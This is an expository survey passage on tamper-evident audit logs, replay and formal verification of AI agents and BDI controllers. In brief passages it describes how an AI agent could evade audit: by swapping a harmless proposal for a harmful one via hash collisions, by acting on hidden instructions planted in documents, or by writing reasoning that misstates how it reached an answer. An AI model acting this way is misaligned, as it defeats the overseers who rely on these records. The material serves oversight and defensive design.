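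Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a policy on requests for personal records. An administrator in the records department has to answer as soon as feasible and within 30 days. Suppose the log covers days 1, 3 and 7 and shows only that Alice requested her medical record on day 3. The residual policy then has two parts:

- An administrator must send Alice a message containing her record by day 33, and answering earlier must not have been feasible.
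- The original policy still applies to every other request.

If the log later shows a message to Alice on day 20, a program can confirm the date and the sender's role. A person still has to judge whether the message contains the record and whether an earlier answer was feasible. If the log is complete through day 34 and shows no message, the policy has been violated, and no later entry can change that.

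Garg and colleagues prove that each round of the algorithm terminates, that the original and residual policies agree on every extension of the log, and that the residual policy contains only statements whose value is unknown. They applied the algorithm to the 84 clauses on transmitting information in HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They estimate that a program could settle every basic statement in 17 of those clauses and at least 80% of the statements in another 24. The other 43 clauses depend more on human judgment.

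Their correctness theorem also shows why old entries must not change. A log counts as an extension of an earlier one only if every statement that was true or false in the earlier log keeps its value. If someone edits an old entry from "rejected" to "approved", the new log isn't an extension, and conclusions drawn from the earlier log may no longer hold. Clause 4 of the Audit Log Integrity theorem rules out such edits within the model.

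### Record formats and traceability scores

Many systems with audit logs have no such theorem. Some define what a record should contain, and others measure how often the records are usable. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a safety system for small language models that makes up to four kinds of decision about a request: whether to admit it, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence to ground an answer, and whether to release the answer. For each decision, a "Decision Trace" records its type, the rule or threshold behind it, the evidence consulted, the outcome, and context such as the time. One sample record shows a request for bomb-making instructions blocked under a rule called "block_instruction_override". These records contain more about the reasons for a decision than Agentic Redux entries do. The paper supports its design with experiments but doesn't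 prove that every decision produces a record.

One of the experiments shows that a system can accurately record a refusal without acting on it. Zhou and colleagues ran 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts through two versions of the system. Both made and recorded the same admission decisions, but one let rejected requests continue. That version stopped 54.0% of the harmful requests, compared with 81.5% for the other. Its "rejected" records correctly described the decisions, but an auditor could easily take them to mean that the requests went no further. In Agentic Redux, the step that writes "rejected" also leaves the domain state unchanged, so this mismatch can't occur in the model for changes to that state.

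*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for recording the reasoning behind an agent's commitments. Each record lists the claim, the evidence and assumptions offered for it, the objections, any missing evidence and a verdict. The rule is "no durable state change without a TRACE record", which is the first formal claim applied to state changes. The store accepts only records that fit the format and never alters them. If a record is incomplete or unreadable, the software that uses it must withhold the action. These rules give an implementer a clear property to prove, but Chang and Chang describe their contribution as the format and its contract, and leave a full evaluation to future work. Checking a record against the format also doesn't show that its content is true, since a language model can fill in the evidence field with a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its proposal.

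A different framework with the same name, from Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, measures traceability in a simulated warehouse robot that makes ten decisions a second. It uses three scores:

- Evidence traceability is the share of factors in a decision that the log links to sensor data.
- Temporal continuity is 1 minus the fraction of time without recorded decisions.
- Decision reconstructability is the share of decisions for which the log contains the action, the alternatives and the rationale.

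Over 500 decision cycles, the scores were 98.6%, 99.0% and 98.1%. A score of 99.0% means that the claim "every decision is recorded" is false. Temel attributes the shortfall to five records lost when writing timed out under high load. High load may well coincide with the incidents that investigators most want to reconstruct, so an average can understate how much the losses matter.

The reconstructability score of 98.1% also conflicts with Temel's report that 23 of the 500 records weren't fully reconstructable, which would give 95.4%. The simulation cuts off the rationale in 2% of cases, and in 2.5% it times out while generating counterfactual conditions, which state what would have changed the robot's choice. Together, these settings would produce about 23 failures, so the result reflects the chosen failure rates more than how a real robot would perform. Even a perfect score would show only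 that all three fields were present. Still, measurements like these can reveal lost writes and timeouts, which a proof about an idealised log assumes don't happen.

### What EU law requires of logs

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. According to Temel's summary of the Act, Article 12 requires logs that make it possible to trace how a system functioned throughout its lifecycle, and Article 19 requires that these logs be kept for six months. Article 12 focuses on events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and supervising its operation.

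In formal terms, Article 12 requires a log that is complete with respect to relevant events, and it leaves much of the judgment about relevance to the provider. It doesn't explicitly require one entry per decision, a reason for each refusal or a guarantee that old entries never change. The retention rule partly covers the last of these, since it forbids deleting entries too early. Neither article requires a proof. A provider could use the Audit Log Integrity theorem as evidence that the log omits none of the gate's decisions, but would still have to show that those decisions include all the relevant events.

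Keeping full records can also require a lot of storage. Temel estimates that full records from 100,000 robots would take up more than 30 petabytes over six months, and proposes keeping full detail for only 24 hours and only summaries of routine decisions after that. The claim that nothing changes later would then no longer hold, at least for routine entries.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. The new date for high-risk systems embedded in products is 2 August 2028, the leasing industry federation Leaseurope reports. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the amendment also exempts products covered by the EU's Machinery Regulation from direct application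 of the AI Act and lets the European Commission add requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation instead. The logging duties for a warehouse robot like Temel's may therefore depend on rules that the Commission has yet to write.

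## Can a decision be reconstructed and explained from its record?

In Sterling's model, nothing can alter an old log entry, but a real log is a file that someone with access can edit. Investigators may also want to rerun a decision from its record or learn the reasons for it, and a complete log isn't enough for either.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, while even a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each log entry stores the hash of the entry before it. Here is a chain of three budget decisions, with invented four-character hashes:

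| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approved: A spends $45,000 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | rejected: B spends $60,000 | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | rejected: B spends $60,000 (second request) | a94b | 52d0 |

Each entry's hash covers its content and the previous entry's hash, which it stores. If someone changes entry 2 to "approved", its hash might become 3f08. Entry 3 would still store the old hash, a94b, so anyone who recomputes the hashes would find the mismatch. To hide the edit, the attacker would have to put 3f08 into entry 3, which would change entry 3's own hash from 52d0. In a longer log, the attacker would have to rewrite every later entry too.

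The method uses no secret key, so an attacker who can edit the file can also rewrite all of it and recompute the hashes. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which describes software that reruns an AI agent until a separate check passes, includes a proof that an edit to any entry except the last is detectable if the attacker can't recompute the later hashes. The last entry, which in that system contains the final verdict on the run, is exposed because no later entry stores its hash. To detect a change to the last entry or a rewrite of the whole file, an auditor needs a copy of the latest hash (52d0 here) from somewhere the attacker can't reach. A copy in an operator's terminal is weak evidence, one in an append-only build log is stronger, and one signed by an independent service is stronger still.

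Hash chains also make legitimate deletion difficult, because removing one entry breaks verification just as an attack would. The software in *Bounded Loops* can therefore only delete whole runs, and it has to remove private data before hashing an entry. Temel's proposal to replace routine robot records with summaries after 24 hours would break such a chain.

### An axiom that no real hash function satisfies

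McCann's Rocq development includes a module of six theorems about hash chains. Among other things, they show that adding a correctly hashed entry keeps a chain valid, that changing any event breaks it, and that every initial part of a valid chain is also valid. An attacker can therefore cut entries off the end and leave a valid chain, so an auditor also needs an independent record of how long the log should be. In *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution*, McCann also proves that the log contains exactly the events of the modelled run.

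Both sets of proofs leave the hash function unspecified and assume that different inputs always have different hashes. No function with fixed-length outputs can satisfy this assumption if its inputs can be arbitrarily long. SHA-256, for example, has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, so among any 2²⁵⁶ + 1 different inputs, at least two have the same hash, which is called a collision.

The theorems hold for functions that satisfy the assumption, such as the function that returns its input unchanged, but with that function each log entry would contain a full copy of all the earlier ones. The assumption is false for SHA-256, which McCann's extracted code uses, so the tamper-detection theorems as stated don't apply to it. McCann acknowledges that connecting the proofs to a real hash function requires further formalization.

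Adding the axiom for SHA-256 specifically would be worse, because a false axiom makes every statement provable. Pirlea discusses this danger for Toychain, a blockchain protocol verified in Coq (now called Rocq). The original proofs assumed that no two blocks have the same hash, so readers had to trust the developers not to have used the assumption to derive a contradiction. Removing the assumption meant changing every proof, and one grew from 10 lines to 150.

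A hash chain needs a much smaller repair. Let r be the original entry, r′ the edited one and h the hash function. The detection proof uses the axiom only to get from r ≠ r′ to h(r) ≠ h(r′). Without the axiom there are two cases:

- If h(r) ≠ h(r′), the hash stored in the next entry exposes the edit.
- If h(r) = h(r′), then r and r′ are a collision.

The theorem then becomes "anyone who edits an entry undetected, without changing later entries, has found a hash collision", which is true for SHA-256. *Generic Authenticated Data Structures, Formally* (Brun and Traytel, 2019) proves a security theorem of this form in the proof assistant Isabelle. *Logical Relations for Formally Verified Authenticated Data Structures* (2025) introduces a logic for reasoning about programs that use collision-resistant hashes.

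The remaining assumption is about how hard collisions are to find. Verified zkEVM's *Collision-Resistant Hash Functions* calls a function collision-resistant if no efficient adversary can find a collision. SHA-256 fails this definition if it is read literally, because a short program that prints a collision must exist, even if nobody knows what it is. The library therefore also needs its second definition, in which the adversary receives a randomly chosen key and must find a collision for the function with that key.

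*Bounded Loops* points out that a weaker assumption than full collision resistance is enough to prevent undetected edits to an existing entry. It is enough that nobody can find a second input with the same hash as a given one. But an AI agent writes part of each entry. If it could find collisions, it could prepare a harmless proposal and a harmful one with matching hashes, submit the harmless one, and have an accomplice swap them later. Ruling this out requires full collision resistance, which means that nobody can find any two inputs with the same hash.

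### Replay as a property of two runs

An intact log can still leave out something that affected a decision. A system is replayable if the inputs it records are enough to determine its decisions. Let In(σ) be the recorded inputs of a run σ and Out(σ) its decisions. The requirement is:

For all runs σ and τ of the system, if In(σ) = In(τ), then Out(σ) = Out(τ).

The recorded inputs must not include the decisions themselves, or the requirement would be vacuous.

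Suppose A has spent $45,000 and B asks to spend €50,000. The gate converts the price at the current exchange rate, but the log records only the request and the total spent so far. The gate approves the purchase at $1.08 per euro, when it costs $54,000, but refuses it at $1.12, when it costs $56,000. The recorded inputs are the same but the decisions differ, so this system isn't replayable.

No condition on single runs, such as an invariant, can express replayability. Let σ be the exchange-rate system's run with the approval and τ its run with the refusal. A system whose only run is σ is replayable, and so is one whose only run is τ. A condition on single runs that accepts every replayable system must therefore allow both σ and τ. But then it also accepts the exchange-rate system, which contains both runs and isn't replayable.

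The usual way to prove such a property is to model two copies of the system as one machine whose states are pairs. An invariant must then hold for every starting pair, be preserved by every step, and exclude every pair that violates the property. A natural invariant is that the two copies agree on everything that can affect a decision. The exchange-rate gate fails to preserve this invariant when it reads the rate, because the two copies may receive different values. If the gate records the rate, the rate becomes one of the inputs that the two runs share, and the proof succeeds.

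### Proof of Execution

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, combine authorization, tamper evidence and replay in one object that a program can check. The object is a triple (C, T, R):

- C is a contract. It specifies on whose behalf the agent acts, what it may do, which version of the policy applies and how long the contract is valid.
- T is a record of signed events. Each event refers to the events that caused it and stores the hash of the previous event.
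- R is the replay context. It contains the versions of the planner and policy, the tool definitions, any random seeds, and the external inputs captured for each event.

A validator first checks that the object is well formed, for example that no event is its own cause and that events affecting the same resource have a definite order. It then makes five further checks. Rhodes and Kang call them invariants, although they apply to a finished record and not to every reachable state of a system:

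- I₁, valid start: there is a single root approval, which the gate signed while the contract was in force, and every effect descends from it.
- I₂, authorized effects: every effect refers to exactly one earlier approval that covers the action, and the contract is still in force when the effect occurs.
- I₃, no effects after refusal: no event that descends from a refusal has an effect.
- I₄, intact history: every event has the correct previous hash, a valid signature from the recorder, and a position that fits the order of causes.
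- I₅ₐ, matching context: the context hash in each event matches the planner version, policy, tool definition, seeds and captured inputs in R.

In one example, a user asks an agent how a share has performed over two weeks. The gate lets the agent fetch prices but refuses when it tries to place an order with a broker. If the record shows a change to trading data after the refusal, the object fails I₃. If the agent places the order anyway and the record omits it, all five checks can still pass.

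The soundness theorem therefore relates the record to what really happened. It concerns an adversary who tries to get a record accepted even though the actual run violated a guarantee, such as "no effect without authorization". The adversary's probability of success is bounded as follows:

P(success) ≤ P(crypto) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

P(crypto) covers forged signatures and hash collisions, and is negligible if the cryptography is sound. The other terms are the probabilities of three failures in the deployed system:

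- ε_tc: an effect is missing from the record.
- ε_dep: a step used an input that nobody declared or captured.
- ε_clock: the recorder's clock went backwards.

Rhodes and Kang don't estimate these probabilities, which depend on factors like how an organization manages its passwords and keys. If the chance of an unrecorded effect is one in a thousand, the bound can't be better than one in a thousand, however strong the signatures are. The theorem also assumes that nobody has stolen the gate's or the recorder's signing keys, and it has no error term for such a theft.

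To support the assumption that no effect is missing from the log, Rhodes and Kang prove a lemma about credentials. It assumes that only the executor's credentials allow persistent changes within the system's declared boundary, that the executor sends an event to the recorder and waits for a signed acknowledgement before each change, and that the recorder's signing key is safe. Every persistent change therefore has an event that the recorder signed beforehand. If the system crashes between the acknowledgement and the change, the log may contain an event for a change that never happened, but every change that did happen is still recorded.

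The lemma covers only persistent changes, but the soundness theorem also needs a record of external effects, such as outgoing emails. Sending an email would therefore have to require the executor's credentials too.

The replay theorem applies to any record that passes validation, under two conditions:

- Determinism: the software that carries out each step always produces the same next state from the same inputs.
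- Declared dependencies: each step declares everything it reads.

Replaying the record then gives the same final result and the same persistent changes as the original run. The proof is an induction over the events in their recorded order. Both runs start from the same contract and context. At each event, I₅ₐ ensures that the replay uses the declared inputs, the second condition ensures that there are no others, and determinism gives the same next state. The exchange-rate gate breaks the second condition if its designers forget to declare the rate. I₅ₐ still passes because it compares only declared inputs. Rhodes and Kang note that a validator can't discover an undeclared input from the record alone.

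The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run. The validator rejected every attack in 10,000 trials with effects that bypassed the gate and 10,000 with altered records. These results confirm that the checks work, but they don't help estimate ε_tc, because the bypassing effects still appeared in the record.

### Storing a model's outputs

Calls to a language model usually break the determinism condition. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the surrounding software uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Always choosing the most likely option removes this randomness, but replies can still vary because servers group requests differently and rounding errors depend on the order of the arithmetic. The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model before an investigator replays a decision. A small difference in the reply can change the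 proposed action and everything after it, so a replay has to read the stored reply instead of calling the model again. In Rhodes and Kang's terms, an uncaptured reply is outside the part of the run that replay can reproduce.

In Agentic Redux, an auditor who has the initial state and the domain module can replay the gate and recompute every automatic decision from the logged actions, their timestamps, and any states the counselor committed. Reconstructing how an agent arrived at a proposal would also require its prompts and replies, which the log omits.

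Prompts and replies take up much more space than decisions. The compressed event record for a standard run in Rhodes and Kang's prototype is about 1.1 kilobytes, but the captured inputs of an agent that reads long documents may add 10 to 100 times as much.

A stored reply also doesn't prove that the model ever gave it. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web*, studied a similar problem, in which a company runs a known program on a server that it doesn't trust. A trusted device records the requests and responses that pass in and out. The server supplies additional logs, which may be false, and a verifier has to judge whether the responses really came from the program. They set three requirements:

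- Completeness: if the server ran the program correctly, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: the verifier accepts only if there is a way of interleaving the requests that fits the recorded traffic and makes the program produce exactly the recorded responses.
- Efficiency: the verifier does only a small fraction of the work of re-executing every request, and producing the logs adds little to the server's usual work.

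Completeness and soundness here concern the verifier's verdict, whereas Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues use the same two words for what a log contains.

To replay a program, Tan and colleagues work out each value it read from the most recent write in the server's log, and check the logged writes by re-executing the requests. A verifier that instead trusted a log of the values read could accept a false response. Suppose nobody has spent anything, but the server refuses A's $45,000 purchase and logs that it read a total of $80,000. Replaying the program with $80,000 reproduces the refusal, so the verifier accepts it. Under Tan and colleagues' method, the server would have to justify the $80,000 by logging purchases that no request had made, which re-execution would reveal. Their verifier for web applications was 5.6 to 10.9 times faster than re-executing every request, and slowed the server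 by about 10% or less.

Even so, the server could choose the results of non-deterministic built-in functions. A language model would give the server much more of this freedom, because no earlier write determines the model's replies. The auditor would have to trust whoever stored the reply, or get the model's provider to sign it.

### Claims that rest on recorded tool results

Even a decision that replays perfectly may have been made for bad reasons. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, presents a system called EG-VAR that labels a factual claim "verified" only if it follows from recorded evidence. The experiments use claims about data tables, and the system handles each one as follows:

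1. Tools query the table. The runtime attaches a token to each result that the language model can't create itself.
2. Rules called lifts connect facts about the table to facts about the world. For example, a lift may specify that an entry in a certain column is the name of a US state. Someone audits these rules in advance for each table.
3. A language model proposes an answer and a Lean proof that it follows from the tool results and the lifts.
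4. Lean's kernel checks the proof. If it accepts, the system publishes the answer as verified. If no attempt succeeds, the system abstains.

Ren's first theorem shows that when a verified claim depends on an axiom reporting an observation, that axiom comes from a tool call in the record. Every other axiom the claim depends on belongs to EG-VAR's fixed definitions, Lean's standard axioms or the audited lifts. The theorem assumes that the Lean file uses only permitted axioms and contains no skipped steps. A separate script can check this assumption, but the system doesn't run it automatically, so an auditor must run it. A second theorem shows that every accepted inference step has passed Lean's kernel.

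Ren compared EG-VAR with three simpler setups that used the same models: the table alone, the table with all the tools, and the table with a selection of tools suited to it. One test used 120 unambiguous claims. In two others, Ren changed values in real tables so that they contradicted what the models had learned in training. The large changes included setting Italy's GDP to $50, while the small ones were between 10% and 25%. The results show how many answers were correct or, for the altered tables, matched the table:

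| Setup | Original tables: Sonnet 4.6 (of 120) | Large changes: Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 (of 20 each) | Small changes: Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 (of 20 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table alone | 107 | 16 / 15 | 10 / 8 |
| All tools | 113 | 16 / 20 | 18 / 20 |
| Selected tools | 114 | 16 / 20 | 18 / 20 |
| EG-VAR | 120 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |

The perfect scores are less impressive because EG-VAR received the correct formal statement of each claim in advance. In a further test on the 120 claims, a language model also had to write the formal statement. Sonnet then answered 84.2% correctly, compared with 89.2% when it had only the table. It misformalized 3.3% of the claims, while the larger model Opus misformalized 1.7% and answered 87.5% correctly. When the formal statement is wrong, Lean can verify a proof of a different claim from the one being checked, and both theorems still hold. The other cases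 without a correct answer involved abstentions, failed attempts, ambiguous claims and errors in the benchmark.

"Verified" also means only that a claim follows from the source. From the altered tables, EG-VAR correctly drew conclusions that are false in the real world.

### When the tool is another model

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, object to treating a statement as well founded just because it came from a tool. In their main example, an agent calls a tool named "risk_expert", which passes the question to a second language model. That model replies "High risk", and the system stores the reply as an observation, just as it would store the result of a database query. An investigator who asks why the system acted learns that the expert tool recommended it, but can trace the basis for that recommendation only to the second model's weights.

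One paper divides tools into observers, such as sensors and database queries, computations, such as sorting, and generators, such as language models. Its theorem makes three assumptions: the system treats statements from agents and tools as interchangeable, it accepts every tool result as an observation, and statements from models can affect which claims it accepts. Under these assumptions, a model's claim can gain support from another model's claim without any new evidence, and using a better model doesn't prevent this. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, but developers can easily build such a system by accident, since most agent software doesn't label its tools by type.

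Ren's experiments avoid the problem because their tools only look up and calculate values from tables. But the theorem about tool results would still hold if someone added a language model as a tool, and a "verified" claim could then rest on a guess. The audited lifts are the best place to prevent this. A lift from "the expert tool returned 'high risk'" to "the tool's reply was 'high risk'" is harmless, but a lift to "the risk is high" needs justification.

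Romanchuk and Bondar go further and hold that a generator's output can never count as an observation, which seems too strict. If a model that reads X-rays has a known error rate on cases with confirmed diagnoses, its output is evidence, much like a laboratory result. The record should then include the error rate and the method used to measure it, so that an auditor can judge how much weight to give the output.

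### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a system can store this text. The text may be useful, but it is another output of the model and is not guaranteed to describe the computation that led to the answer. A model can do part of the work without writing it down, or settle on an answer early and then produce a plausible argument for it. Training can also reward reasoning that looks convincing, whether or not it is accurate.

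Ren's altered tables show how easily a record could misstate what produced an answer. In six of 40 cases with the full set of tools, Sonnet could query the table but gave the real-world answer from its training instead. A log that listed the table as the source of those answers would have been wrong. An instruction hidden in a document can also make a record misleading. Rhodes and Kang point out that such an instruction can change what an agent proposes without any visible change to the agent itself.

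A proof in EG-VAR avoids this problem because it is meant to show that the answer follows from the recorded evidence, not to describe the model's thinking. The proof is valid even if the model guessed the answer from memory and looked for a proof afterwards. For a medical bill, such a proof can show that the insurer's rules allowed the charge, but not whether the agent proposed it because of the patient's test results or because of a hidden instruction in an email. To investigate that, someone could rerun the model many times with and without the email and compare how often it proposes the charge.

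## What can be proved about an agent that reasons from explicit beliefs?

Sterling's proofs cover the gate and hold whatever the proposer suggests. A proof can also cover the proposer's choices if the proposer is a program with readable rules, such as a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. A BDI agent stores its beliefs, goals and plans as explicit data, and an interpreter chooses each action by matching the plans against the current beliefs and goals. Researchers have built BDI agents to control satellites, unmanned aircraft and robot arms.

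A belief here is an entry in a database, such as "thruster x is broken". A goal, or desire, is a condition that the program tries to bring about, and an intention is a goal for which it has selected a plan. These terms are metaphors and don't imply that a program has beliefs in the human sense, as Webster, Cameron and colleagues point out in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*.

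### How a plan leads to an action

In Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification, each plan has the form

trigger : guard ← body

The trigger is an event, such as a new goal or the loss of a belief. The guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals. If the guard holds when the trigger occurs, the agent can carry out the body, a list of steps that may change its beliefs or send commands to the motors.

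Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe a cruise-control agent whose goal is to drive at the speed limit. In words, two of its plans are:

- When the agent adopts the goal, if it believes it can accelerate, it accelerates and then waits.
- When it stops believing "safe", if it doesn't believe the driver is braking, it brakes.

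The agent believes it can accelerate if it believes "safe" and doesn't believe the driver is accelerating or braking. Other software converts distances and speeds into beliefs, so the agent's plans deal with only a few yes-or-no facts.

### Believed safe and actually safe

Dennis and colleagues argue that the most important thing to verify about such an agent is that it never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. Nobody can model the real world completely, and a proof about the world can hide its assumptions deep inside a model. A proof about choices can leave most of the world out. With G for "at all times" and B(p) for "the agent believes p", the usual safety claim and their replacement for it are:

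- G ¬bad: nothing bad ever happens.
- G B(¬bad): the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening.

They paraphrase the second formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". But that is a weaker claim, G ¬B(bad), which an agent with no beliefs at all would satisfy. The property they actually verified for cruise control avoids this problem by requiring a positive belief. With A(x) for "the agent performs action x", it is:

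G(A(accelerate) → B(safe))

If the sensors fail and the agent loses all its beliefs, it can't accelerate without violating this property.

The car could still crash while the property holds. To prove that it never hits the car in front, one has to add:

- Correct sensing: when the agent believes "safe", the distance and speeds really do meet the condition that "safe" stands for.
- A correct model of the environment: a car that meets this condition can always brake in time, whatever the car in front does.
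- Working actuators: the car brakes and accelerates as commanded, within the assumed reaction time.
- Another property of the agent: it brakes whenever it stops believing "safe".

For their model of the environment, Dennis and colleagues rely on a separate proof by Loos and colleagues about the motion of cars. That proof requires a moving car to brake whenever it isn't at a safe distance. The property verified for the agent only forbids accelerating, so a car that held its speed would satisfy it. The agent has a plan for braking, but the property doesn't establish that the plan always takes effect.

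A mistake in the definition of "safe" would also go unnoticed. Suppose the software ignored a reaction time of one second. At 30 metres per second, the agent would believe "safe" when it was 30 metres too close, and the proof about its choices would still be valid.

A simpler example shows a complete derivation. A robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person trapped under rubble. Model checking proves that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. Dennis and colleagues then add three assumptions:

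- The robot believes it sees the person exactly when both are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person doesn't move.

Suppose the robot never believes it sees the person. By the model-checking result, it eventually believes it is in the person's square. By the second assumption this belief is true, and by the first assumption the robot then believes it sees the person, which is a contradiction. So the robot eventually finds the person. The proof would fail if the person could move, because they might crawl into a square the robot had already searched. The second assumption is also easy to violate, because the program records the robot's new position before it sends the command to move, so the belief is false if a wheel gets stuck.

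### Exploring every combination of perceptions

AJPF, the model checker for Gwendolen programs, extends Java PathFinder, a NASA tool that runs a Java program through all its possible executions. The Gwendolen interpreter is written in Java, so AJPF checks the agent's actual code and not a separate model of it. For the agents above, the method works as follows:

1. The user lists the perceptions that the agent could receive. Dennis and colleagues read these off from the code that converts measurements into beliefs.
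2. A small test environment replaces the sensors and motors. It supplies the agent with a random selection from the list.
3. At each random choice, AJPF splits the run and follows every possible outcome.
4. If some run violates the property, AJPF returns it as a counterexample.

The cruise-control agent has four possible perceptions: "safe", "at speed limit", "driver accelerates" and "driver brakes". AJPF must therefore check 16 combinations each time. This reverses the arbitrary-proposer assumption, because the AI's rules are fixed and the listed perceptions can occur in any combination.

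### A satellite, an aircraft and a taxi

Dennis and colleagues applied the method to an agent that flies a satellite in formation. Its programmers hadn't written it with verification in mind, and had already tested it in simulation and on hardware. Model checking still found sequences of events that it couldn't handle, such as a report of a newly broken thruster arriving after the agent had aborted its manoeuvre. The team added plans for these cases and then verified properties such as the following on a laptop:

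| Property | Thrusters that can fail | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If planning and manoeuvres succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | none | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, if switching fuel lines also works and no fault is beyond repair | x | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | x, y, z | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

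They also checked that the agent leading the formation never believes it has assigned one satellite to two positions. However, the formula they print only rules out a satellite assigned to the left, middle and right positions all at once, so it allows one assigned to both left and middle.

For unmanned aircraft, regulators need evidence that the software makes the decisions a competent pilot would make. An earlier study, by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, checked an agent with 36 plans against three of the UK's Rules of the Air:

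- Turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on.
- Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- Don't taxi without permission.

The first two rules can conflict, so the agent gives priority to avoiding a collision. The researchers removed that priority to imitate a programming mistake, and AJPF detected the resulting fault, in which the agent would start turning right and then turn left to navigate.

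A later version of the agent can break the head-on rule when obeying it would be dangerous. If the other aircraft is already banking to its own left, a right turn makes a collision more likely, so the new agent turns left as well. The original property is false for this agent. Three properties replace it, covering the cases where the other aircraft intends to turn left, intends to turn right, or has an unknown intention. AJPF showed that the agent satisfies all three, but it can't show that the amended rule is a good one.

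The same study used a simpler model of the aircraft, in the probabilistic model checker PRISM, to measure how much obeying the rule depends on correct sensing. With a sensor that detects 95% of head-on aircraft, the probability of obeying the rule throughout a run was only 87%, probably because a run can include several encounters.

The later study by Webster and colleagues covers 23 properties, based on the Rules of the Air and on interviews with experts about good airmanship. Three of the rules, on turning right, taking all possible measures to avoid a collision, and not flying dangerously close to other aircraft, became a single formula. With F for "at some time", it is:

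G(B(intruder aircraft) → F B(emergency-avoidance phase))

This formula doesn't include turning right. Webster and colleagues assume that the route planner will steer the aircraft to the right once the phase begins. The formula also has no deadline, so an agent that entered the phase after a collision would satisfy it.

Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, programmed an agent to drive a taxi that carries passengers around a grid with fixed obstacles. When a collision is unavoidable, the agent must aim for an obstacle it believes will cause low damage or, if there is none, moderate damage. AJPF verified this for a scenario with one ride and three obstacles, which produced 25,465 states. "Damage" here means damage to the taxi. A pedestrian would usually damage a car less than a wall would, so on a real street an agent could satisfy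 this property by choosing to hit the pedestrian.

### Finding the reason for a choice

A BDI agent selects a plan because the plan's trigger occurred and its guard held, so a log of triggers, guards and beliefs contains the actual reason for the choice, unlike a language model's written reasoning. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose a design in which a BDI agent makes the high-level decisions and a component called the Explainer stores the sensor data, the beliefs derived from them and the plan that each event triggered. Other components may communicate directly with each other only if they send the same information to the agent and the Explainer.

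In one example, a rover patrols a store of nuclear waste and measures radiation at a series of waypoints. On the way from waypoint A to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. When an operator asks why, the Explainer can trace the decision from the sensor reading to the belief that there is an obstacle, and then to the new plan. It answers that there is an obstacle between A and B and that the rover is not supposed to collide with obstacles.

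An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The agent then evaluates the instruction without carrying it out, and the Explainer reports what blocked it, for example that X is too close to a waste drum. This dry run would probably require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle. It also tests only what the agent would decide given its current beliefs. Showing that the rover never chooses to approach a drum too closely, whatever its map contains, would still require a proof.

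These explanations go back only as far as the sensor data. If a neural network misclassified a shadow as an obstacle, the rover would give the operator the same explanation as for a real obstacle. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest also showing the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle. They have not yet implemented the architecture.

### The growth of the state space

An agent with n yes-or-no perceptions can face any of 2ⁿ combinations each time its perceptions update. Dennis and colleagues couldn't check their strongest single-satellite property with all three thrusters at risk, because the automaton representing the property became too large to build in a reasonable time. AJPF is also slow because it runs the real program. Webster and colleagues' simpler aircraft models took milliseconds to check with other tools, while their Gwendolen agent took minutes or hours. *Model Checking of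 vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) cites a property that took 65 seconds to check with the model checker SPIN and nine hours with AJPF.

One solution is to check each agent separately, which avoids exploring their combined states. Dennis and colleagues add a second robot, which lifts rubble, to the search example. AJPF proves that the searcher sends a message if it finds the person, and that the lifter eventually believes the person is free if it receives such a message. If messages always arrive, these two results imply that whenever the searcher finds the person, the lifter eventually believes the person is free.

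Yang and Holvoet instead translate the agents into a form that faster model checkers can use. Their language, vGOAL, describes each agent's beliefs, goals and action rules. They prove that the translation preserves the agents' behaviour. They tested it on three warehouse robots that carry workpieces and compete for access to locations. With one delivery per robot, the system had 1,799 states and the whole process took less than two minutes. With three deliveries per robot, it had 45,743 states and took more than seven hours, about 95% of which went into generating the model.

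A quicker way to search large cases for errors is to check each robot alone with its different kinds of delivery, and then all three robots together with one delivery each. For the seven-hour case, these 11 smaller checks took about 25 minutes. Any error the checks find is real, but they can miss others, such as a conflict that occurs only when one robot has started its second delivery and another is still on its first.

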